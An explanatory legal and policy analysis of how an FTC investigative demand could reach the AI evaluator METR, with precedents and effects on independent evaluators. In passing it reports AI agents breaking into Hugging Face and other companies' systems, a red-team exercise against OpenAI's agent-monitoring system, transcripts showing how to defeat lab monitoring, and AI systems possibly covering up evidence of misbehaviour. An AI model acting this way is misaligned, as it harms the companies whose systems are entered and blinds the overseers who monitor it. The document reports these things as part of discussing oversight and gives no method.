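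The FTC is now testing the limits of its authority over nonprofits. In June 2026, the FTC and several states sued the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), which publishes guidelines on medical care for transgender people. The plaintiffs allege that false claims in guidelines and training materials helped providers promote treatments, according to Georgetown Law's *Federal Trade Commission v. World Professional Association for Transgender Health*. The FTC argues in its complaint that clinicians use the guidelines to sell medical services.

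A similar theory could in principle apply to METR, with labs using its findings to sell AI models. But WPATH is a professional association, and some of its members earn money from the treatments in its guidelines, so it resembles the dentists' association more than METR does. The FTC defended the suit on 18 August in its *Brief in Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026), and WPATH filed further motions to dismiss in September.

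None of this limits the FTC's power to demand evidence. Under 15 U.S.C. 57b-1, the agency can send a civil investigative demand to any "person" who may have information relevant to unfair or deceptive practices, including any "association, or other legal entity". METR is plainly a legal entity, so it can receive a demand even when the FTC is investigating someone else's practices.

The American Academy of Pediatrics, a 501(c)(3) charity like METR, tried to use its nonprofit status to resist an FTC demand about its guidance on transgender children. In March 2026, Ferguson replied in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the academy had confused the FTC's power to sue with its broader power to investigate. He cited an earlier FTC decision that the agency may take evidence from an organisation it cannot sue if the evidence helps it investigate one it can sue.

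Ferguson also relied on rulings that an agency may investigate whether it has authority over an organisation. The FTC asked the academy for financial statements, details of members' benefits and information about its ties to drug companies. The equivalent questions for METR would cover its donors, salaries, agreements with labs and the value of its free tokens. The FTC could ask these questions to establish its authority, so they would not prove that it suspected METR of anything. The academy's demand described the subject of the investigation as the academy "or any other person", which also leaves unclear whether a recipient is a target or a witness.

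### How a demand for METR's transcripts would proceed

In this hypothetical example, the FTC uses a real procedure to order METR to hand over every transcript from its 2026 tests of unreleased models, along with its messages with the labs about what it could publish.

Before the FTC can issue a demand, its commissioners must have passed a resolution authorising compulsory orders on the subject, and one of them must sign the demand. The resolution does not have to name METR. For the academy, the FTC used a 2019 resolution on health products and a 2021 resolution on practices affecting children. For METR, it could probably use a ten-year resolution from November 2023 on products and services that use AI.

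The demand must state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law that conduct may have broken. Here the conduct might be labs misleading customers about the security of their agents. Once the FTC serves the demand, METR has 14 days to meet with FTC staff to discuss how it will comply.

This meeting may be METR's best chance to reduce the work. Its time horizon tests alone involve about 1,000 runs per model, so tests of five models would produce about 5,000 transcripts. METR might offer the runs its reviewers flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. FTC staff can accept such offers. For example, they agreed to limit several of their requests to the academy to material from 2015 onwards. Ferguson still criticised the academy for requesting a meeting only on the last permitted day and apparently offering no narrower version of the demand.

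If METR and the FTC could not agree, METR could petition the FTC to quash or limit the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. The FTC's own commissioners would decide the petition, which would have to include all of METR's objections and supporting evidence. Petitions and the decisions on them are generally public, so filing one might reveal a demand that outsiders had not known about.

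If METR objected to the amount of work, it would need to support the objection with figures. The FTC's test is whether compliance "threatens to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder" the recipient's normal operations. The academy's head of information technology swore that the searches would be laborious and take significant time, but did not estimate how much, and the FTC rejected the argument. METR could provide an estimate. For example, if its staff needed 30 minutes to check each transcript for confidential material, 5,000 transcripts would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person. That is a heavy burden for an organisation of METR's size, though the FTC might respond by giving it more time.

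The demand sent to the academy was not especially large. Ferguson compared it with a demand sent to another nonprofit, the Police Protective Fund, that contained 76 written questions and 53 requests for documents. Cooperation does not always end the requests. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, told the FTC that it had produced more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten working sessions, but that staff still wanted more.

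If METR lost its petition and still refused to comply, the FTC would have to ask a federal district court to enforce the demand. METR would face no penalty until a judge ordered it to comply. Judges usually enforce a demand if the agency has authority to investigate, the requests are clear enough and the information is reasonably relevant. They do not require evidence that anyone broke the law. If METR disobeyed the order, the judge could hold it in contempt of court.

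If METR handed over the transcripts, the FTC would have to keep them largely confidential. Material that the agency obtains through such demands is exempt from public-records requests under the FTC Act, and the agency generally cannot publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. But federal law lets it share such information with federal and state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement, and with foreign agencies under further conditions.

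Congress can also obtain the material, although the FTC would have to notify METR. The transcripts could also become evidence in a lawsuit against a lab, and METR or the lab could then ask the judge to seal them. The main danger with a transcript that shows how to defeat a lab's monitoring may be that more organisations would hold copies.

### What a confidentiality agreement with a lab can prevent

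METR's confidentiality agreements with labs are private contracts, so they cannot cancel a legal duty to provide evidence. They also do not create a legal privilege like the one that protects a client's conversations with a lawyer.

A confidentiality agreement can stop METR from volunteering information, so METR might have to refuse if an FTC lawyer informally asked for a lab's transcripts. A formal demand would change this, because confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. They often require the party that receives the demand to warn the other party first and disclose no more than it must. The lab could then ask the FTC to narrow the demand or treat particular passages as confidential.

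METR has not published how its agreements with labs deal with legal demands, and the wording could matter. An FTC demand carries no penalty until a court enforces it, so a lab could argue that the law does not yet "require" METR to disclose anything and that METR should wait for a judge's order. That argument would probably fail if the agreement expressly mentions civil investigative demands or similar orders.

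METR's working arrangements may protect the labs better than its contracts do. The FTC can demand documents that METR possesses or controls, but METR's staff read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices and took no copies away, so METR has none to hand over. Files on the equipment that Anthropic has given METR's staff since October may also be under Anthropic's control rather than METR's. The FTC could still demand the staff's notes and ask them to testify about what they saw.

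METR's codenames for unreleased models would not help much, because the FTC could simply ask which model each one refers to.

### TRUSTe and the liability of certifiers

The FTC has previously charged a certification company with deceiving consumers. TRUSTe sold privacy seals, which websites displayed to show that their privacy practices met its standards. It told the public that it rechecked every certified site each year, but the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and 2013. In a settlement announced in November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting how it certified companies.

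This part of the case would fit an AI evaluator that claimed to have done work it had not done. For example, an auditor might tell the public that it tests a lab's safeguards every quarter when it has skipped two quarters, and the lab might use this claim to attract customers. A paid auditor under the White House accord could easily be in this position.

METR is further from a deception case than an evaluator that charges labs or sells seals, because it does neither and usually describes the limits of its work. It would come closer if, for example, it said that several people had checked a test for cheating when nobody had. A result that later turned out to be wrong would be a weak basis for a case, even though the FTC does not have to prove intent. The First Amendment protects research much more strongly than advertising, and METR openly corrects its mistakes.

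The other charge against TRUSTe is more relevant to system cards. TRUSTe was a nonprofit until 2008, and the FTC alleged that it later kept certifying websites that still described it as a nonprofit. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from this charge because the misleading statements were on the clients' websites. The charge rests on the legal idea that a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive. Ferguson invoked the same idea against the academy in 2026, although he had taken a narrow view of it in his Rytr dissent.

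Under this theory, an evaluator could be at risk if it approved a lab's misleading description of the evaluator's findings. METR approves the final text of some summaries that labs publish. The FTC would still have to show that the text misled consumers and that the agency had authority to sue METR, a nonprofit. TRUSTe could not contest the FTC's authority on that ground, because it was a for-profit company by the time the FTC charged it.

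### Media Matters and retaliation

A nonprofit has a better defence against an FTC demand under the Constitution than it does in arguing that compliance is too burdensome. The Constitution bars an agency from using an investigation to punish people for what they have said.

Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the media, reported in November 2023 that advertisements on X had appeared next to antisemitic posts. It also reported that X's owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued Media Matters. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded records from the group, but federal judges blocked those demands. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a 16-page demand as part of its investigation of advertising boycotts. That investigation later led the FTC to sue three advertising groups.

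The FTC demanded 20 categories of information from Media Matters, including budgets, its methods for assessing news sources, the data and code behind its studies, and its communications with other groups. Media Matters sued, and in August a district judge issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the demand while the case continued.

The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to suspend the injunction. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), two of the three judges refused. They first considered whether Media Matters had sued too early, since the recipient of an FTC demand normally has to wait until the agency tries to enforce it. But Media Matters had sworn evidence that, because of the demand, some groups had already stopped communicating with it and its staff had held back from reporting on the FTC. If Media Matters had to wait,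 the FTC could prolong this harm by never going to court.

The judges then considered retaliation. A recipient has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the agency's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the action. At this stage the FTC disputed only the cause. The majority found enough evidence to leave the injunction in place:

- Officials and Musk's companies had pursued Media Matters almost continuously since the article appeared.
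- The FTC's demand was very broad and did not name the suspected violation, as the law requires.
- Ferguson had spoken of investigating advertiser boycotts and of "progressives" who fight disinformation while he was seeking to become chair.
- He had hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters, one of whom had called it "scum of the earth".

Judge Walker dissented, noting that the article did not mention the FTC, that it was a year and a half old, and that the agency had sent 17 demands in the same investigation. The majority stressed how unusual the facts were and that Media Matters might still lose at trial. So the ruling helps other recipients mainly by showing the kinds of evidence they would need.

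The appeals court never ruled on the injunction itself. It heard arguments on 13 April 2026, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Three days later the FTC withdrew the demand, saying its settlement with the advertising groups had resolved the issue. According to a statement from Media Matters, Thomas Berry of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, had watched the arguments and thought the FTC would probably lose.

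Media Matters dropped its case on 4 May. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that Media Matters said the FTC had confirmed the group was not currently a target and had agreed never to send it a "substantially similar" demand. That promise applies only to Media Matters.

### First Choice and the challenges of 2026

The most important recent ruling on demands to nonprofits concerned a state official rather than the FTC. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a religious group that runs anti-abortion pregnancy centres, for records that included donor information. On 29 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with First Choice in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* and sent the case back to a lower court.

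Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a demand for private donor information can discourage people from supporting a group even if only officials will see it, according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026). The ruling settled whether First Choice could sue. The Court held that it could because it had shown a present injury, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) overstated the decision by reporting that the justices had found a likely First Amendment violation.

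First Choice still weakens one of the FTC's usual replies, that a complaint is premature. A month earlier, Ferguson had said this of the academy's complaint about freedom of association, partly because the FTC had not tried to enforce its demand. A nonprofit now has a much better chance of getting a judge to hear such a complaint early, at least if the demand seeks the names of private supporters.

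Lower courts soon applied First Choice to the FTC. On 7 May, Judge James Boasberg blocked the agency's demands to WPATH and the Endocrine Society, a medical association, ruling that both were probably retaliation for protected speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026). In a part of the WPATH ruling quoted by Techdirt, he cited First Choice and objected to the FTC's requests for members' communications, including future ones.

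A judge in the academy's case seemed less convinced. Law360's *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission et al* (2026) reports that on 21 May the judge wondered whether it would set a bad precedent to call a demand retaliatory just because officials had attacked the treatment it concerned. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refocuses Investigations of Three Transgender Health Groups* (2026) reports that the FTC then withdrew all three medical demands as of 17 June, citing the evidence it had gathered against WPATH.

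| Recipient | What happened in court | What happened to the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Media Matters | Judge blocked the demand in August 2025 | FTC withdrew it in April 2026 |
| NewsGuard | Appeals court heard arguments in October 2026 | FTC withdrew it in April 2026 |
| Global Disinformation Index, a British nonprofit that rates news sites | Sued in November 2025 | FTC withdrew it in April 2026 |
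| Endocrine Society | Judge blocked the demand in May 2026 | FTC withdrew it in June 2026 |
| WPATH | Judge blocked the demand in May 2026 | FTC withdrew it in June 2026, then pursued its own lawsuit |
| American Academy of Pediatrics | Judge expressed doubts in May 2026 | FTC withdrew it in June 2026 |

These withdrawals helped the recipients but also kept appeals courts from settling how far the First Amendment limits FTC demands. In October, judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the investigation and a related merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

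Other courts have been more sympathetic to the government. In August a federal appeals court refused to treat President Trump's goal of ending gender-affirming care as a reason to quash a subpoena to a provider, according to ABC News' *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena* (2026). Ferguson also lists several appeals courts that have doubted whether a retaliatory investigation can violate the First Amendment.

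Where METR sued could therefore matter. The federal appeals court that covers Berkeley ruled in 2022 that Twitter could not yet challenge a Texas demand because nobody had tried to enforce it. First Choice makes that ruling less secure, but METR would probably still prefer to sue in Washington, as the academy did despite being based in Illinois.

### How METR's position compares

Like the nonprofits that won injunctions, METR publishes research protected by the First Amendment on matters of public debate, and it depends on outsiders who share information with it. If labs stopped sharing information because of an FTC demand, METR could offer the same sort of evidence of harm that Media Matters did.

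METR would have much more trouble proving retaliation. The press criticism of METR in September came from journalists and commentators, and Ferguson has made no known public statement attacking METR or its findings. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack also gives the FTC an obvious legitimate reason to want METR's files, and any court would probably give that reason a lot of weight.

The wording of a demand could change this assessment. METR would have the weakest case against a request for transcripts and notes from the 2026 incidents. Its case would be stronger if the FTC asked for the names of private donors, its staff's discussions of AI policy or its contacts with journalists, since these have little to do with how an agent attacked Hugging Face. It would also help METR if the demand did not name the suspected violation, or if internal FTC messages showed that officials wanted to punish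 METR for supporting regulation.

Some requests that were intrusive for Media Matters would be less so for METR. The FTC wanted the data and code behind Media Matters' studies, but METR already publishes much of the data and code behind its time horizon estimates. METR's confidential work for the labs is more sensitive, but mainly because it involves commercial secrets, which the FTC can demand and still keep confidential.

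Even if METR persuaded a judge to block a demand, the FTC could seek much of the same evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic. The appeals court in the Media Matters case said the injunction did not affect the FTC's demands to anyone else.

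## What the investigation could change for independent evaluators

No lab, evaluator or funder appears to have publicly linked a change in its behaviour to the FTC's naming of METR. The possible effects are therefore mostly predictions, although some have already happened to other organisations that faced official inquiries. The effects on an evaluator would depend largely on how it works.

### Testing from outside and from inside

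An FTC demand would reveal little new if an evaluator tested a model that anyone can use and published its tasks, transcripts and scores. Investigators might get drafts, messages to the lab and notes on how staff scored disputed runs. The lab would have no new reason to share less, because it shared only a product it already sells. METR's time horizon tests of public models come close to this arrangement.

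An evaluator that works inside a lab under a confidentiality agreement has much more material that an FTC demand could reach. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR listed three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

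The FTC can demand the existing documents from Anthropic itself, but the answers and interview notes exist only because METR asked questions. If an engineer tells an evaluator that a safeguard rarely works and the evaluator writes it down, that creates a record the lab might never have made.

| | Public model, published transcripts | Work inside a lab under a confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|---|
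| What the public already has | Tasks, transcripts and scores | Conclusions, and the evidence the lab allowed the evaluator to publish |
| What a demand could add | Drafts, messages to the lab, notes on disputed scores | Redacted passages, written answers, interview notes, private reports |
| How the lab could limit its exposure | Close the evaluator's account | Share less, answer orally, keep files on its own computers |
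| Why the lab might still cooperate | It needs to do nothing except keep selling the model | It wants a credible outside opinion |

A recent example shows how much the confidential part can contain. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

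The public learned about this gap without an FTC demand because METR's terms allowed METR to disclose it. An evaluator with weaker publication rights might have known about the gap but been unable to disclose it, and an FTC demand would then make much more difference.

### Whether labs will share less

A lab that expects its evaluator's files to reach the government has reason to be careful about what it shares with the evaluator. It might also worry about losing legal privilege, since a company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider can lose the right to keep that advice out of court.

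But this reason is weaker for most of what labs share, because OpenAI and Anthropic received their own demands in October, so refusing METR a document would not keep it from the FTC. A lab would gain most by not creating new records, such as frank written answers. METR's formal access could therefore stay the same, or even grow, while METR learned less from its conversations with labs.

Independent evaluators' access has grown so far. Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR on 15 October, the day after the FTC sent its demands to the labs. A week later, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of updates. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors.

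This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in access, but it doesn't show that the investigation had no effect. Anthropic had promised the access in September, before the FTC official named METR, and the OpenAI exercise may also have begun before then. The White House accord gave both labs a separate reason to bring in evaluators, and they might have shared more without the investigation.

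If a lab restricts an evaluator next year, people may wrongly blame the FTC. Anthropic had already imposed stricter requirements on outside hacking tests by 31 August, after the summer's incidents, as Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes.

A better test may come from METR's Frontier Risk Report, an exercise METR designed to repeat periodically. If one of the four labs from the first round dropped out of the next, or sent summaries instead of its models' raw reasoning, it would be worth asking why.

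### Whether evaluators will write less down

Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins already face this problem. In 2020 a federal magistrate judge ordered Capital One to hand over the security company Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach, although the bank's lawyers had arranged the work. The researchers Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods later interviewed people across the industry and found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a report at all, because an opponent might use it in court.

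This possible harm has some of the best evidence behind it. The same could happen at an AI evaluator without anyone destroying a document or breaking the law. Staff could stop taking notes in interviews, or settle doubts by phone. A reviewer who would have written "the lab's monitoring seems very weak" in a draft might write "some questions remain" instead.

The comparison is imperfect because those security firms work for the breached company, usually under the direction of its lawyers. METR takes no payment from labs and publishes much of its work. It also has a scientific reason to keep records, since it cannot recheck a judgment about a transcript unless someone wrote down how it was reached.

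Labs would also be worse off with less written questioning. In one review of sabotage risk, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about training methods that might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. A lab that answered only through lawyers might not have discovered the miscommunication.

Nothing METR has published since September suggests that it has become more guarded because of the FTC. On 6 October it argued that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that labs should protect the tools that record agents' actions, treating them as critical security infrastructure. In November it published its disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold for automated research.

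Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, had argued for more openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (25 September 2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity. She said that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, and labs rarely make claims about risk precise enough for anyone to check. She also argued that nobody can develop good standards while relying on judgments that outsiders cannot examine. If evaluators responded to FTC demands by writing less, they would make this problem worse.

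Apollo Research and the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of independent evaluators, do not appear to have announced any change in how they keep records or handle confidential material in response to the investigation.

### Costs, staff and funders

Legal work takes up a larger share of a small organisation's resources than of a lab's. If METR's staff had to spend 2,500 hours checking transcripts, as in the earlier example, that would be about 4% of a year's work for the 32 technical and operations staff listed on its website. The disruption could be worse, because the work would fall on the few people who know the transcripts.

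METR can afford lawyers. A legal bill of $1 million would be about 1.4% of the $71 million in commitments it had raised by mid-August. The same bill could force a group of three academics to shut down. An FTC demand to METR might therefore discourage small evaluators more than it damages METR.

The FTC also has some reason to avoid going to court over a demand. Ferguson told MLex that enforcing a civil investigative demand "is itself litigation and expensive", though he was explaining why he would sue a company without waiting for its answers if he already had enough evidence. That threat means little to a charity that the agency probably cannot sue, and it does not reduce the cost of a demand that the FTC decides to enforce.

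There is less evidence on funders. The FTC investigated the Global Disinformation Index, a British nonprofit, over its ratings of news sites. The index said in its lawsuit that the investigation had significant consequences and that its funding had dropped since November 2024, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Ferguson signed the demand after he became chair in 2025, so that period includes months before the demand, when the index was already under political attack. The drop cannot be attributed to the demand alone.

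METR's large fundraising total doesn't show whether the investigation is deterring donors, because it predates the FTC's announcement. No donor has publicly withdrawn over the investigation, but donors who decide not to renew a grant rarely say so publicly. The same is true of researchers who turn down a job because they don't want lawyers reading their messages.

### The Stanford Internet Observatory

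Inquiries can weaken a research group even if no court rules against it, as happened to the Stanford Internet Observatory. The observatory, founded in 2019, studied false claims and abuse on the internet. During the 2020 US election, it worked with other researchers to track false claims about voting, and they reported some to social media companies. Republicans accused the researchers of helping the government censor conservatives.

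In 2023 a House committee led by Jim Jordan subpoenaed Stanford for records, and a conservative legal group sued over the research. The observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, left that post in November. In June 2024 Platformer reported that Stanford had not renewed research director Renée DiResta's contract, and that the lawsuits and inquiries had cost the university millions in legal fees. The observatory also gave up its research on elections.

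Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said work on child safety would continue. It also said the founding grants would soon run out, so politics was not the only possible cause of the cutbacks. The inquiries probably made new funding harder to find, but outsiders cannot say how much of the damage they did. Later that June, too late to help the observatory, the Supreme Court threw out a related case about government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show they had a right to sue.

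The closest parallel with METR is the cost of answering demands for private messages, whatever the outcome. The comparison otherwise fails. The Stanford observatory's opponents objected to what it said and to whom, but no FTC official has publicly attacked METR's findings. Congress could also publish what it obtained from Stanford, while the FTC must keep most of what it collects confidential.

The observatory was part of Stanford, which could pay large legal bills but had many other interests to protect and could decide that one research group was not worth the trouble. METR has no parent institution to pay its bills or close it. It had also just raised money, while the observatory's grants were ending.

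METR is more exposed than the observatory in one way, since it needs a lab's permission to examine an unreleased model, while the observatory could do much of its work by reading public posts. If METR seriously declines, the most likely cause is therefore a loss of access to the labs' models rather than a loss of donors, though so far the labs are giving it more access.

### Findings that carry more weight

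An investigation could also make evaluators' work matter more. Before the FTC confirmed its investigation, a senator had already used METR's report on the Hugging Face attack to question OpenAI. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited the report in a letter to Sam Altman about the attack, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*. He asked why OpenAI had limited the data to a short period, and whether it had refused METR and Redwood anything they requested.

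Altman could answer or ignore those questions, but the FTC could demand the same information from METR. METR's record of requests and refusals would show whether OpenAI's answer was complete. A lab that knows this has a reason to describe its evaluators' access accurately from the start.

The same mechanism applies to a lab's description of an evaluator's findings. Today, if a lab misstates them, the evaluator can complain in public but risks losing the next invitation. The evaluator would be in an easier position if an agency could find the misstatement on its own by comparing the lab's description with the evaluator's private report.

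Courts may also want this evidence. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group says OpenAI broke California's computer-access law. It is seeking a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems without permission, not money. OpenAI has called the suit completely without merit.

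The group's lawyers could use METR's report to decide what to look for, but a judge might not accept a published report as proof of what the agents did. The lawyers might need the transcripts, or testimony from the people who read them. They could seek both by subpoena whatever the FTC does, so the FTC is not the only concern for labs that want to keep an evaluator's files out of court.

If METR's evidence carried more weight, it would also face more scrutiny. OpenAI's lawyers would surely ask how METR checked the AI assistants that did most of the reading, and how many errors it missed. These questions would be unpleasant for METR but would improve its evidence.

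An FTC demand would give the agency METR's files, but it would not give evaluators any right of access. METR would still need OpenAI's consent to evaluate its systems again. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Blumenthal introduced with Senator Josh Hawley in 2025, would go partly in this direction by requiring developers of advanced AI to give the Energy Department information about their systems before deployment. The investigation may strengthen the case for such a law by showing how much information the government has to collect after the fact, but it does not replace one.

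### Safe harbours for testers

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who meet certain conditions, or punish them in other ways. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise this to people who test their models in good faith and follow established rules for reporting security flaws. Companies would agree not to take legal action against these people or close their accounts.

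The proposal depends on who decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected that Meta and Anthropic at the time reserved this decision for themselves, which left researchers dependent on the judgment of the company they might embarrass.

Progress since then has been patchy. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law against bypassing digital locks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects some lab employees who report serious dangers, but METR's staff are not lab employees, even when they work in Anthropic's offices. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt for good-faith AI research. Meanwhile the labs have invited a few chosen evaluators inside, but this doesn't help researchers who haven't been invited.

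A safe harbour offered by labs would not stop an FTC demand. It helps most with testing from outside, where the main risks are that the lab closes the evaluator's account or sues. Evaluators working inside a lab would need a different promise, for example that the lab will not end their access because they complied with a legal demand. That promise would also be hard to enforce, because the lab could let the agreement expire.

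### Possible remedies

Congress could create a legal privilege for evaluators, like the one for lawyers and their clients. Labs could then speak frankly, and evaluators could keep full notes. The main objection is that the privilege would hide evidence of harm from the agencies meant to stop it. A lab could tell its evaluator about a dangerous flaw and do nothing, knowing that agencies could not obtain the evaluator's notes. Such a privilege would be hard to defend after a summer in which agents broke into other companies, and one broad enough to reassure labs would probably hide too much evidence.

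Narrower statutory protection looks more promising. US law already bars people who sue for damages over an air crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence, though they can still use facts from other sources. A similar rule could let an agency read an evaluator's notes but stop private plaintiffs from using them as evidence. Congress could also protect evaluators from lawsuits over honest findings.

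Deciding who qualifies for protection is difficult. Hackers will claim to be evaluators if anyone can, but requiring approval means that whoever grants it can exclude critics. Protection should also not cover careless tests that harm strangers, as the British test in July could have done.

Labs and evaluators could agree on better disclosure rules without waiting for Congress. Their contracts could specify who warns whom when a demand arrives, how long the lab has to object, and that the evaluator may comply without penalty. The contracts could also require the evaluator to publish how it judged the lab's redactions. METR (2026) did something similar in its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, where it assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

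These rules would take little effort to adopt and would remove some of the uncertainty, but private contracts cannot bind the FTC. The rules also leave the lab with most of the power. For example, EconoTimes reports that under the October arrangement, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories of sensitive information. An outside referee for disputed redactions would help, if both sides could agree on one with the right expertise.

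Public funding could pay for lawyers and secure record-keeping, and reduce evaluators' reliance on donors and free tokens. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to have a plan by 15 December for how government could help evaluators who work inside labs. The plan is meant to cover who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. It is odd for a lab to write rules for its own inspectors, though it does know what they need to see.

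The main objection to public money is that it gives officials another way to punish an evaluator. An administration that disliked a finding could cut a grant more easily than it could win a dispute over a demand. Long grants from a body outside the White House's control would reduce this risk, and so would money from several governments. METR already gets some from Britain and the European Union. But a lab could still refuse to admit a publicly funded evaluator, so public funding would work best alongside a legal right of access.
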